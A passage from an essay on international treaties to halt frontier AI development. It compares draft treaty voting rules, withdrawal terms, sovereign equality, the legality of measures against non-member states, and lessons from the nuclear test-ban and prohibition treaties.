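The two drafts differ in what an outside country gets by joining. Under either, it could buy chips and use them under supervision. Under the book treaty, it would also get a vote in the conference and could win a seat on the council. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country that joined to escape sanctions would have to obey whatever limits the United States and China later agreed on.

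Leaving has consequences nearly as severe as never joining. A party may withdraw with 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests. During that year it must surrender its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable, and other parties may still attack it afterwards if it tries to build superintelligence. For the United States, leaving would mean giving up almost three-quarters of the world's AI compute. The right to withdraw therefore gives a frontier state little assurance that it could not get stuck in a halt, which makes the voting rule more important to it and the book treaty harder for it to accept.

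In practice, a frontier state might withdraw from the agreement and keep its chips. Scher and colleagues concede that barriers to withdrawal are hard to enforce, and mention stronger barriers left out of the draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently disable the other's chips, or they could keep important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner withdrew. The second option would give the host countries more power over the halt than a vote in the conference would.

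### What happens when nobody agrees

Because both drafts are of unlimited duration, a council that cannot agree leaves the halt in place. Scher and colleagues see this as a strength, since it protects the limits against short-term pressure to relax them. But a deadlock also prevents the council from tightening them. If training methods improved threefold a year despite the ban on research, after three years a training run of 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train today, so the halt would weaken without a vote. The Director-General could lower the limit in an emergency, but only for 30 days without the council's approval. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, either power could veto the change at once.

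Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, proposes the opposite default, in which the halt would end after five years. In that time a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, which would need the parties' agreement. If the parties could not agree on conditions, the halt would end unless they agreed to extend it by two years. Finke wants the parties, not the organisation, to make the final decision because some governments fear AI more than others, and the organisation might choose conditions that some of them found too strict or too lax.

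The default can matter more than the number of votes. The table shows the chance that the halt ends if each council member decides independently and is equally likely to want it to continue or to end.

| Votes needed to change the default | If the halt continues by default | If the halt expires by default |
|---|---|---|
| Both of 2 members | 25% | 75% |
| 10 of 15 | 15% | 85% |
| 8 of 15 | 50% | 50% |

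With a council of two, changing the default from continuing the halt to ending it triples the chance that the halt ends, even though nobody's opinion or voting power has changed. Under simple majority rule, the default makes no difference if everyone votes. A government that expects to want AI development to resume should therefore worry less about who else has a vote if the halt has an expiry date. If the halt instead continues until both powers agree to end it, a government that fears AI should be more willing to accept a council of two.

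A government that prefers the default can also demand something in return for giving it up. If the halt were permanent and the United States wanted to resume, China could withhold its consent until Washington loosened its chip export controls. If the halt were about to expire, the government more eager to build could demand concessions for extending it. If those talks failed, the halt would lapse and the farmer in Malawi would face the danger again, even though no government had voted to expose him to it.

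Finke also acknowledges that, with a fixed date, developers who expected the halt to lapse would spend its last years preparing to race, and lobbyists would know exactly when to apply pressure. New START, the last treaty to limit American and Russian nuclear weapons, shows how fragile such renewals can be. The two governments extended it by five years only days before it was due to expire in February 2021, Russia later suspended its participation, and the treaty has now expired.

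Finke would let a party leave with four months' notice, a third of the period in the MIRI-linked drafts. The period is short because a country outside the agreement that acquired enough chips to catch up might build a large data centre in about four months, and the parties would want to be free to respond in time. If no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, Finke would omit the right to withdraw. A halt that included every capable state could therefore bind its members more tightly, which gives the frontier states a reason to offer other countries terms they would accept.

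### A treaty that leaves lifting to an agency

An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023), also sets the limit at 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. But it bans possessing and using models above the limit as well as training them, so people would have to give up many existing models. Any two states could bring the treaty into force by ratifying it, even Iceland and Malawi, whose halt would not stop anyone who is building frontier AI. The MIRI-linked drafts do not specify how many ratifications they need, so they leave open who decides to start a halt.

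The parties to Miotti's treaty would meet every year to review the limit, but the treaty has no voting rule for these meetings. *Taking control*, a 2023 policy paper that refers to Miotti's treaty, likewise has signatories "discuss possible changes" to the limit at least once a year. Under its plan, the first country to adopt a national cap would draft the treaty, which would give that country considerable power if others could then only accept or reject the text.

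An international agency that the parties promise to negotiate later would decide whether to lift the moratorium. It could do so once it had "compelling evidence" that it was able to build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. The agency would also do research on powerful AI, so it would be judging its own work. Its scientists might be the best informed people in the world on whether these systems could be built safely, but they would also have spent years trying to make that possible. The treaty doesn't settle which governments would control the agency, and the dispute over votes is mostly about that control.

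If the negotiations failed, nobody would have the power to lift the moratorium under this clause. The parties could still end the treaty by unanimous consent, which Finke notes is always allowed under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. A government that preferred a permanent halt could therefore get one by preventing the agency's creation. Any government that disliked the result could withdraw with six months' notice. It could also keep its chips, which the MIRI-linked drafts would not allow.

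### Who would judge public buy-in

The Future of Life Institute launched the Statement on Superintelligence in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and under control, and until there is "strong public buy-in". More than 50,000 people had signed it when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it. The Statement is one sentence long and does not name anyone to judge whether either condition is met. Because both are required, anyone with the power to declare one unmet could veto lifting the ban.

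Scientific consensus may be hard to judge, even though it looks like the easier condition. Governments could appoint a council of experts, but Finke points out that they might disagree with it about how to weigh unemployment against extinction or how much risk to accept. Finke also expects that a survey of AI experts in the United States and China would currently give contradictory answers with no clear majority. Whoever chose the experts could largely determine the answer.

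Someone must decide which public counts before public buy-in can be measured. Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*, reports a poll in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute presented the result as the view of "humanity", but the institute had polled only Americans. Suppose 70% of people in the United States and China wanted to lift a halt, and 40% of people elsewhere did. A poll in the two frontier states would show strong public buy-in, even though 54% of humanity would be against lifting the halt.

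The wording of the question would matter too. Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement has not said whether they would accept a 1% risk once scientists had agreed. People in some countries could not safely answer honestly, and a government that wanted to resume development could choose when to ask. An independent citizens' assembly, such as the one Landemore proposes, could hear the evidence before it decided, but someone would still have to decide how to select its members and whether its answer was binding.

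Scher and colleagues quote the Statement and present their agreement as an example of what such a ban could look like. But the conditions they suggest for lifting the halt do not include public support, and their articles do not make anyone responsible for measuring it. The United States and China would in effect judge whether the rest of the world had agreed. The book treaty leaves the judgement to more governments, but eight of them could raise the limit without asking the public in any country. For a test of public support to be meaningful, a treaty would have to settle in advance who asks the public, in which countries, and how large a majority counts as strong, because once someone proposes lifting the halt, every government will know which answer it wants.

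## Sovereign equality and votes by state

Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the US and Chinese governments could set the limits for every country that joined and lift the halt without asking any of them. Other governments would probably object that all states are equal in law, and Article 2(1) of the United Nations Charter bases the organisation on "the sovereign equality of all its Members". This principle protects a state from obligations it has not accepted, but it does not give that state a vote on what other states do.

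### Equality in law

The Swiss jurist Emer de Vattel wrote in 1758 that "a dwarf is as much a man as a giant", and that a small republic is as sovereign as the most powerful kingdom. Koskenniemi and Kari (2020) explain in *Sovereign Equality* that all sovereigns are equal in that each is subordinate to nobody. The United Nations' *Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (1970) lists what follows from this. States are "juridically equal" whatever their economic or political differences. Their territory is inviolable, each may choose its own political and economic system, and each must keep its international obligations in good faith.

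The list does not include equal votes. The UN Charter combines the principle of sovereign equality in Article 2(1) with a veto for the five permanent members of the Security Council, and every UN member accepted both on joining. If Malawi ratified a treaty that gave all the votes to the United States and China, the treaty would be lawful, because a state exercises its sovereignty when it accepts an obligation. Malawi could also agree in advance to whatever limits the other two later chose.

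Many newly independent states wanted equality to mean more than this. Koskenniemi and Kari write that former colonies hoped the 1970 declaration would address the world's military and economic inequalities, while Western delegates stressed equality before the law. The former colonies tried and failed to add a right of states to dispose freely of their natural wealth. The same dispute could arise over a halt. Malawi and the United States have the same legal right to refuse a treaty, but only the United States could then train a frontier model.

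### Whom a halt treaty binds

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (United Nations, 1980), a treaty creates no obligations or rights for an outside state unless that state consents. Article 35 requires the state to accept any obligation expressly and in writing. The United States never ratified the convention, but lawyers generally regard the rule in Article 34 as customary law that binds every state. The commentary *1986 Vienna Convention. Article 34* (2025), on a parallel rule for treaties with international organisations, calls consent a fundamental principle and notes that the drafters argued mainly about its consequences and exceptions.

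A treaty's rule can still bind states that never joined it if the rule becomes customary law. That would require widespread practice by states that regard the rule as legally binding, and a state that objected from the start would usually be exempt.

A halt agreed between the United States and China would therefore put no legal duty on Brazil. If a Brazilian laboratory trained a model with 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, Brazil would not have violated any treaty. Both 2025 drafts presume that such a laboratory is trying to build superintelligence, but Brazil would not have to accept that presumption.

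Article 34 lets outside states refuse limits that other states want to impose on them, but it gives them no say when those states lift their own limits. If the United States and China lifted their halt, they would impose no obligation on Malawi, so Malawi would have nothing to refuse. To object, it would have to rely on other law, such as each state's duty to prevent activities on its territory from seriously harming other countries, and argue about a danger that experts disagree about.

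### Measures against outsiders

States that did not join the halt would have no duty to obey it, but member states could still put pressure on them. The table shows what would make each form of pressure lawful.

| Measure against a state outside the halt | What it would need |
|---|---|
| Refusing to sell it chips or chip-making machines | Usually only compliance with the seller's own trade treaties |
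| Obliging all other countries to stop selling too | A Security Council decision, or each seller's agreement |
| Inspecting a data centre on its territory | Its consent, or a Security Council decision |
| Blockading its ports | Security Council authorisation, or a valid claim of self-defence |
| Bombing a data centre | Security Council authorisation, or a valid claim of self-defence |

No general rule obliges one state to trade with another. In 1986 the International Court of Justice rejected Nicaragua's claim that an American trade embargo breached the ban on intervening in its affairs, although it found that the embargo violated a treaty of friendship between the two countries. Most states now belong to the World Trade Organization, whose rules restrict export bans but make exceptions for security. States that joined a halt would probably rely on those exceptions if they restricted exports.

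An embargo that crippled a country's whole economy until it signed would be easier to challenge than a refusal to sell it data-centre chips, which denies it the means of creating the danger. The 1970 declaration forbids states to use economic measures to coerce another state into giving up the free exercise of its sovereign rights, though governments disagree about how far this ban reaches. The treaty that accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would restrict sales of AI chips and also of any other chip made with a 28-nanometre or newer process, a technology from around 2011 that many ordinary products use.

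The members could stop only their own sales, and would need the Security Council to make everyone else stop. The Council would first have to determine, under Article 39 of the Charter, that the outsider's AI programme threatened the peace. Article 41 would then let it order sanctions, which all UN members have agreed in Article 25 to carry out. Such a decision takes nine of the Council's 15 votes, and any permanent member can veto it.

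The Council might even be able to extend the halt itself to every UN member. In Resolution 1540 of 2004, it ordered all states to pass laws to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The order also bound states outside the treaties on those weapons. A similar resolution on AI would be compatible with Article 34, because states accepted the Council's powers when they joined the UN. So Brazil could be legally bound by a halt without having voted on it in a treaty conference or in the Council.

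The Security Council could enforce the halt against Brazil but not against the United States or China, the two states most able to break it, because each could veto sanctions against itself. The UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from votes on settling it peacefully, not from votes on sanctions.

Force is much harder to justify without the Council's authority. Article 2(4) forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, and Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The book treaty cites Article 51 in support of its Protective Actions and adds that self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". This argument is legally weak because training a model is not an armed attack. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, and they often cite an American formula from 1841 that requires a need that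 is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". A training run that takes months would usually leave time to go to the Security Council, and nobody could be sure that the finished model would attack anyone.

The closest precedent is Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi reactor that it believed would produce nuclear weapons. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike as a violation of the Charter. The more recent attacks on Iran that Scher and colleagues cite show that states sometimes attack nuclear sites without the Council's permission, but they do not make such attacks lawful. A state would have a better case if an outsider's AI were already doing damage comparable to a military attack, such as destroying that state's power grid.

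Article 2(4) also prohibits threats of force, so a treaty that announced its members' readiness to bomb outsiders might be unlawful before anyone acted on it. People who expect superintelligence to kill everyone may reply that obeying the Charter is not worth extinction. That could be a good moral defence for breaking the law, but any government could make the same argument from its own risk estimate, even if it mainly wanted to cripple a competitor.

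### One vote per state

Suppose a halt could be lifted only by a vote of all 193 UN members, with one vote each, as in the General Assembly. The Assembly can only make recommendations on peace and security, so the treaty would have to make the result binding. Such a vote would give every government an equal say, but it would fall far short of giving every person at risk an equal say.

Worldometer's *population by country* lists UN-based estimates for 2026. The 97 least populous members, from Hungary down to Tuvalu, would form a majority. Together they have about 285 million people. The world has about 8.30 billion, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026), so their share is

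285 million ÷ 8.30 billion ≈ 3.4%

States with 3.4% of humanity could therefore lift the halt against the wishes of the other 96 members, which have nearly everyone else. The Assembly requires a two-thirds majority on important questions, but the 129 least populous members could reach it with 727 million people, or 8.8% of humanity. A two-thirds rule would also let the 65 least populous members keep the halt in place, although their 78 million people are less than 1% of the total.

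These are extreme cases, since Hungary, Laos and Libya have little reason to vote together. But a government or company that wanted the halt lifted could pay them to. Paying $100 for each resident of the 97 smallest members would cost about $29 billion, which might be cheap compared with the profits from resuming development.

Differences between individuals are even larger. India has 1,476,625,576 people and Tuvalu has 9,362. If each country has one vote, a Tuvaluan's share of their country's vote is about 158,000 times an Indian's. The proportionality principle would justify this only if a Tuvaluan had about 158,000 times as much at stake, but death in an AI catastrophe would be about as bad for either of them.

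One argument for giving states equal votes is that a halt treaty would bind every government in the same way, so each has a claim to an equal say over the duties it imposes. Another is that small peoples would have almost no influence if only population counted. Tuvaluans, for example, are about one in every 900,000 people. These are reasons to protect small states from large ones, but they don't justify letting states with 3.4% of humanity expose everyone else to the danger.

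A treaty could instead require two majorities, one of states and one of population. The European Union does this for many decisions, which need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of its people. If lifting a halt required more than half of states and more than half of humanity, the 97 smallest members could not do it alone. Neither could the seven most populous countries, although they have 51% of the world's people.

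### Governments that nobody elected

Even if votes were weighted by population, governments would still cast them, and many people did not choose their government. Sovereign equality does not depend on how a government was chosen. Koskenniemi and Kari describe its formalism as a rule against discriminating between the "just" and the "unjust". China and India therefore have the same legal standing, though only India's government has to win competitive elections.

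A dictator would die in an extinction along with everyone else, so he may want to avoid one as much as his people do, but his interest in the benefits of AI may differ from theirs. In the earlier example with invented numbers, people outside the frontier states each gained 2 from lifting the halt and, at a 5% risk of catastrophe, expected to lose 5. Suppose the ruler of one of these countries would gain 12, through payments from a foreign company or better surveillance of his opponents. At the same 5% risk, he could expect to be 7 better off, while each of his subjects could expect to be 3 worse off. He would vote to lift the halt at any risk below 12%, although his people would want to keep it at any risk above 2%.

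Elected leaders can have private interests too, and voters rarely choose a government for its AI policy alone. But elections give people some chance to punish a leader who takes such risks for private gain.

Taking votes away from unelected governments could leave their people worse off. If China had no vote, 1.4 billion people who cannot vote out their own government would also be left out of the international vote, and Beijing would have little reason to stay in the halt. Lagerspetz's condition that people must be able to authorise their representatives supports a narrower conclusion, that an unelected government's vote can show that the state agrees to lift a halt but is poor evidence that its people do. A treaty might have to count such votes anyway, but the treaty's supporters should not then describe the result as humanity's consent.

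### Population or its square root

If votes depended on population, the obvious rule would give a country with twice as many people twice as many votes. In 1946, while governments were discussing the design of the UN, the British scientist Lionel Penrose argued that this would give people in large countries too much influence. His argument was roughly as follows:

1. In a national vote with two options, one person changes the result only if everyone else is evenly split.
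2. If n people each choose independently, as if by tossing a coin, the chance of an even split is about √(2/πn). With every resident voting, that is about 1 in 120 in Tuvalu and 1 in 48,000 in India.
3. A Tuvaluan is therefore about 400 times as likely as an Indian to decide how her country votes, although India has 158,000 times as many people.
4. To give both women the same influence on the world's decision, India's delegate needs about 400 times as much power as Tuvalu's. This is the square root of 158,000.

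Penrose's argument concerns a delegate's chance of deciding the outcome, which differs somewhat from the number of votes the delegate holds. In a large assembly, the two are often close enough to proportional that square-root weights are a reasonable approximation.

Many decisions in a halt have more than two options. A compute limit, for example, could be set anywhere on a scale. *On the Democratic Weights of Nations* (Kurz, Maaser and Napel, 2015) models decisions of this kind. In the model, each delegate wants what the median voter at home wants, and the assembly adopts the position of the median delegate, counted by voting weight. In a country of n people, each person has a one in n chance of being the median voter. To give people in different countries equal influence, a country with four times as many people should be decisive four times as often.

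A large country gets part of that advantage without extra votes. If people form their opinions independently, the median of a large group is usually closer to the centre of world opinion than the median of a small one. When a country has four times as many people as another, its median is typically half as far from the centre, so its delegate is about twice as likely to be in the middle. Doubling the delegate's votes supplies the rest, which again gives the square-root rule, though for a different reason.

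But the result depends on people forming their opinions independently. If people in the same country share a government, news sources and economic interests, the median opinion in a large country may be as far from the centre as the median in a small one. Kurz and colleagues find that once opinion divides strongly enough along national lines, votes should be proportional to population. If all Indians wanted the same thing, for example, India's vote would express the wishes of 1.5 billion people and should count accordingly.

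The table shows how much the choice matters. It gives each country's votes for every one that Malawi has.

| Country | One vote per state | Square root of population | Population |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1 | 8.1 | 64.8 |
| China | 1 | 7.9 | 62.0 |
| United States | 1 | 3.9 | 15.3 |
| Malawi | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuvalu | 1 | 0.02 | 0.0004 |

Opinion on lifting a halt would probably divide along national lines, because people in frontier states would tend to gain more from renewed development. Population weights therefore seem fairer for that decision. Square-root weights might suit a rule change that divided people about as much within countries as between them. Governments may care less about this reasoning than about which weights favor them. Kurz and colleagues mention that Polish leaders invoked Penrose's square-root rule when the European Union negotiated the Lisbon Treaty, and that politicians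 tend to cite it when it serves their interests.

Population weights can still misrepresent people if each country casts its votes as a bloc. Suppose 51% of people in the seven most populous countries wanted to lift the halt and everyone else in the world wanted to keep it. The seven governments would have a majority of the votes, although only 26% of humanity agreed with them. A treaty could avoid this by letting each country split its votes to match opinion at home, but this would work only where somebody could measure that opinion honestly.

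### Treaty bargaining as a say

States can also influence a halt by negotiating its terms before anyone votes. *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* (2024), a chapter in the same volume as Warren's, argues that fair bargaining can satisfy the affected-interests principle. A state that can refuse an agreement, or hold out for better terms, has some power over what happens to it. The chapter favours bargaining over a centralised world authority, which would probably be tyrannical in the near future.

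On the chapter's account, bargaining is fair only if nobody uses force or fraud and the parties have power in proportion to their stakes. Those stakes depend mainly on how badly each party would fare without an agreement. The average Bangladeshi has more to lose than the average American if climate talks fail. Leaving aside the difference in population, Bangladesh should therefore have more say in what the two countries agree to.

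In practice, as the chapter acknowledges, whoever has least to lose tends to have the most power, because they can most easily walk away. Marx made this point about workers, who need a wage to live, and employers, who can usually wait.

A halt would have the same problem. Suppose the US government values a halt at 60 and a continued race at 40, as in the earlier example, while Malawi values the halt at 60 and the race at only 10. Malawi has 50 at stake and the United States has 20, so on this principle Malawi should have two and a half times as much say, again leaving aside population. But if the halt depended on a deal between them, the United States could demand concessions worth almost 50 to Malawi, while Malawi could demand concessions worth less than 20 to the United States. In practice Malawi's position would be even weaker, because the United States and China could agree on a halt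 without it.

In ordinary life such imbalances can even out, because people with similar resources make many agreements and each person puts the most effort into those that matter most to them. But if a mistaken decision to lift a halt led to extinction, no later agreement could make up for it.

Threats make the bargaining even less fair. Under Article 52 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty is void if a state signed it because of a threat or use of force that violates the UN Charter. A country that joined a halt for fear of an unlawful strike on its data centres could argue that its signature did not count. When the convention was drafted, developing countries wanted this rule to cover economic pressure too, but had to settle for a separate declaration condemning it. A signature obtained by cutting off a state's chip supply would therefore probably be legally valid, but it would not show that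 the state had a fair say.

*Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle* describes four ways to correct unequal bargaining between workers and employers, each with a counterpart in negotiating a halt. One is to improve the weaker side's alternatives, as unemployment insurance does. Frontier states could promise countries access to existing medical AI whether or not they signed. Another is to regulate the terms directly, as minimum-wage laws do. A halt agreement could guarantee every party a basic allowance of monitored compute. A third is collective bargaining. The United States and China could ignore a refusal by Malawi, but if a hundred states refused together, companies might try to escape the halt by moving to any of them.

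The last remedy replaces bargaining with joint decisions, much as German companies give workers seats on their boards. Lifting the halt probably requires this remedy. When a halt begins, its members have reasons to want other countries' cooperation, including on inspections and chip controls. By the time they want to lift it, they may need nothing from Malawi. So Malawi would have to secure a say over lifting the halt while others still wanted its signature. That say would have to cover raising the compute limit as well as formally ending the treaty.

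## What two nuclear treaties and survey experiments show

Malawi could bargain for a say in lifting a halt only if the frontier states valued its cooperation. Defenders of capability-based weighting often assume that a halt will hold as long as the capable states consent to it. Critics assume that states excluded from the decision will be less willing to comply. Two nuclear treaties provide some evidence about these factual claims. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty cannot take effect until 44 states with nuclear technology have ratified it, while the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect without any nuclear-armed state.

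### The test ban and its 44 vetoes

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Governments negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, where every member had to agree, but India blocked the text and the talks ended that August. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by a vote on 10 September (IPPNW, *30 years later*, 2026). The vote was 158 to 3, with India against.

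India could still stop the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty from taking effect. The treaty will take effect only 180 days after all 44 listed states, including India, have ratified it. These states had nuclear power or research reactors when the treaty was negotiated, according to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*. By July 2026, 188 states had signed the treaty and 179 had ratified it, according to the CTBTO (2026), the organisation preparing for it to take effect. Nine of the 44 still have not ratified it.

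| Position on the test ban | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but never ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Ratified, then revoked the ratification in 2023 | Russia |
| Never signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

Seven of the nine have nuclear weapons. The other two, Egypt and Iran, have never tested one, yet either could keep the treaty from taking effect even if the other eight ratified. The participation argument supports a veto for states that could wreck an agreement by staying out, but a list based on reactors also gives a veto to many other states. A halt treaty with a similar list might name the 32 countries that host AI-specialised data centres. Even if each independently had a 95% chance of ratifying, there would be only a 19% chance that all 32 did.

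A state can also use another state's refusal as an excuse for its own. When Russia revoked its ratification, it said it was matching the United States, which had signed the treaty in 1996 but never ratified it.

### Testing without a treaty in force

Nuclear testing almost stopped anyway. States carried out more than 2,000 test explosions in the five decades before the treaty, about 40 a year. Since 1996 the CTBTO has counted tests on ten occasions, about one every three years. The three listed states that never signed carried out all of them. India and Pakistan each tested on two occasions in 1998, and North Korea tested six times between 2006 and 2017.

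The test-ban treaty explains only part of the decline in nuclear testing. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991 and the United States in 1992, all before the treaty was written. Governments that intended to test also had a reason not to sign. India had prepared a test in late 1995, before it was outvoted in the General Assembly, so that defeat explains at most part of its decision to test in 1998. Still, signing has some legal force, because the Vienna Convention bars a state that has signed a treaty from defeating its purpose while ratification is pending.

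The missing ratifications have done more damage to verification. More than 90% of the 337 planned monitoring facilities are running, and they detected all of North Korea's declared tests. But no state can demand an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force. In 2026 the United States alleged that China carried out a very small nuclear test at its Lop Nur site in June 2020. China denies it, and the monitoring data are inconclusive, as Daryl Kimball explains in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026). President Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis".

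Inspectors might have been able to settle the accusation, but they cannot be sent until the treaty takes effect, and the United States and China are two of the states blocking it by refusing to ratify. Their refusal has helped preserve the uncertainty that one of them now cites as a reason to test.

Once the treaty was in force, neither of them could veto an inspection, because any 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council could order one. Every listed state must consent before the treaty takes effect, but a majority can then enforce it. The arguments about participation and enforcement seem to support a similar division of power for a halt. However, a state that can block a treaty from taking effect can use that power to avoid any later rule it dislikes.

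### What states without nuclear weapons achieved

The history of nuclear testing mostly supports the claim that what matters is the consent of the capable states. Governments able to test decided whether explosions stopped or continued. But countries without nuclear weapons also contributed, since they make up most of the 89 that host monitoring facilities. Without those facilities, it would be harder for any nuclear-armed state to trust that its rivals had stopped testing.

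Popular pressure mattered too. According to IPPNW, a medical movement against nuclear weapons, protests against the health and environmental effects of testing led to a 1963 treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, underwater and in space. France did not join and kept testing above the Pacific. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand sued France at the International Court of Justice over the fallout, and the next year France announced that it would move its tests underground. Australia and New Zealand had no nuclear weapons and no vote on French tests, but they helped change how France tested.

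France then went on testing underground for another two decades, which met much of its neighbours' complaint without France giving up its tests. An AI company that resumed frontier training might have no equivalent way to keep the danger away from other countries.

Living in a capable state did not guarantee a say either. Tina Cordova's family lived in New Mexico when the first atomic bomb exploded there in 1945. She told the General Assembly in August 2026 that they "were never warned before or after of the danger", according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). Giving the US government a vote on a halt could similarly leave out Americans who fear AI, if officials decided in secret.

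### A majority without the bomb

In July 2017, 122 states voted to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans developing, possessing and using them. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. The nuclear-armed states did not take part, but ratification by any 50 states was enough, and the treaty took effect without them in January 2021.

By December 2026 the prohibition treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to Islands Business' *Nuclear ban treaty review opens amid rising global threats*. That is 101 of the 197 states counted in Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW*. The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) records that parties and signatories became a majority in September 2025. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, nor has any of the 33 "umbrella" states, which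 rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection. All 54 African states support the treaty in some form, while 33 of 47 European states oppose it.

The parties to the nuclear ban treaty ended their first review conference on 4 December 2026, after five days, having adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026). Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration rejected nuclear deterrence as a "fallacy". The conference also agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear weapons, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it. A large membership did not prevent agreement, which counts against the argument that only small groups can act quickly, although the governments most likely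 to object were not members.

### Effects on arsenals, money and norms

The prohibition treaty has had no visible effect on the size of nuclear arsenals. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. Of these, 9,745 were in military stockpiles for potential use, about 130 more than a year earlier. SIPRI, the Stockholm research institute that published the estimate, reports that the total is still falling. This is because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired warheads, as they were long before the treaty was adopted in 2017. SIPRI (2026) also found that states increasingly rely on nuclear weapons as instruments of national power. Arsenals might have grown faster without the treaty, but these figures are not evidence that they would have.

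For a time, the treaty seemed to discourage investment in nuclear weapons producers. Muñoz's *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry* reported that the number of financial institutions with significant exposure to these companies had fallen by a quarter since the treaty took effect, to 260. The next count, in ICAN and PAX's *Investing in the Arms Race* (2026), was 301, which reversed nearly half of the fall. The institutions' holdings of shares and bonds had grown by more than $195 billion to over $709 billion, according to the two groups' project Don't Bank on the Bomb. That is an increase of about 38%, although higher share prices may explain part of it.

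Both groups campaign against nuclear weapons, so they had no reason to exaggerate this reversal. The earlier fall shows only that some investors left after the treaty took effect, and they may have left for other reasons. Altiorem's *Moving away from mass destruction* summarises a report that linked 109 institutions' policies against investing in nuclear weapons producers to the norm behind the treaty. But a bank that sells its shares may have little effect on a weapons producer if another investor buys them.

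The evidence on norms is harder to judge. The Ban Monitor reports that the treaty has recently gained parties at about the same pace as the biological weapons and non-proliferation treaties at the same age, and that those treaties also took years to gain authority. Each new party promises never to build nuclear weapons or rely on an ally's. But the governments whose behaviour would have to change most are moving in the opposite direction. The Ban Monitor itself reports that many umbrella states are taking on more direct nuclear roles. NTI's *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* notes that opponents also call the treaty divisive and say it could undermine the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

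The two largest nuclear powers have done far more to reduce arsenals. The world had around 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s, and most of the cuts since then came from decisions and agreements by Washington and Moscow, in which other countries had no vote. Those countries also had no vote when New START expired in February 2026, and no way to keep its limits in place. The president of the General Assembly told the review conference that the United States and Russia now have no binding limits on their strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972.

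### How far the nuclear cases apply to AI

Giving up nuclear tests was a comparatively small sacrifice. The United States had already carried out more than a thousand and could maintain its weapons with the help of computer simulations and laboratory experiments. Under an AI halt, frontier states would give up new medicines, faster growth and perhaps a military advantage. The testing moratorium therefore does not show that these states would stop AI development without a treaty in force.

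An AI halt may also tolerate fewer breaches. States have tested nuclear weapons on ten occasions in 30 years without ending the moratorium, and most countries were no less safe the day after a North Korean test. People who fear superintelligence think a single successful training run could kill everyone. If they are right, a halt that worked only as well as the test ban would fail. An effective halt would need the consent, or at least the restraint, of every state able to carry out such a run.

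The comparison with the prohibition treaty may be too pessimistic. Governments keep nuclear weapons because they believe the weapons protect them. If a state developing frontier AI came to fear its own systems, it would have a reason to join a ban, which nuclear-armed states lack. But if officials in Washington and Beijing did not fear their AI, a ban signed by a hundred other governments would probably do as little to stop training as the prohibition treaty has done to reduce arsenals.

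States outside the AI frontier have more leverage over AI than the prohibition treaty's members have over nuclear weapons. A ban that included all the main suppliers of chips, memory and chip-making machines could slow new construction even if the United States and China refused to join. But three of those suppliers, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, rely on the American nuclear umbrella. The Netherlands voted against the prohibition treaty, and Japan and South Korea did not take part in the vote. They might be just as reluctant to join an AI ban that Washington opposed.

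Neither treaty shows what would happen if the capable states joined and then needed other countries' agreement to stop complying. Any nuclear-armed state can end its testing moratorium alone, and New START expired. The nuclear record therefore strengthens the case for giving frontier states a veto over joining a halt, but adds little to the case for letting them lift it alone.

### Experiments on which rules people accept

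The claim that excluding others reduces compliance depends partly on whether people care how an international body makes decisions. Political scientists have tested this with survey experiments, in which they randomly assign people to see different versions of an institution and compare their answers. Because the assignment is random, any systematic difference in the answers should come from the institution's design.

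*Public Opinion on Institutional Designs for the United Nations* (Ghassim, Koenig-Archibugi and Cabrera, 2022) reports the experiment closest to the dispute over a halt. The researchers surveyed people in Argentina, China, India, Russia, Spain and the United States, according to Ghassim's summary for Democracy Without Borders, which campaigns for a more democratic UN. The survey varied the UN's authority over its members and who is represented in its decisions. It used a conjoint design, which varies several features of an institution at once to estimate how much each one matters to people.

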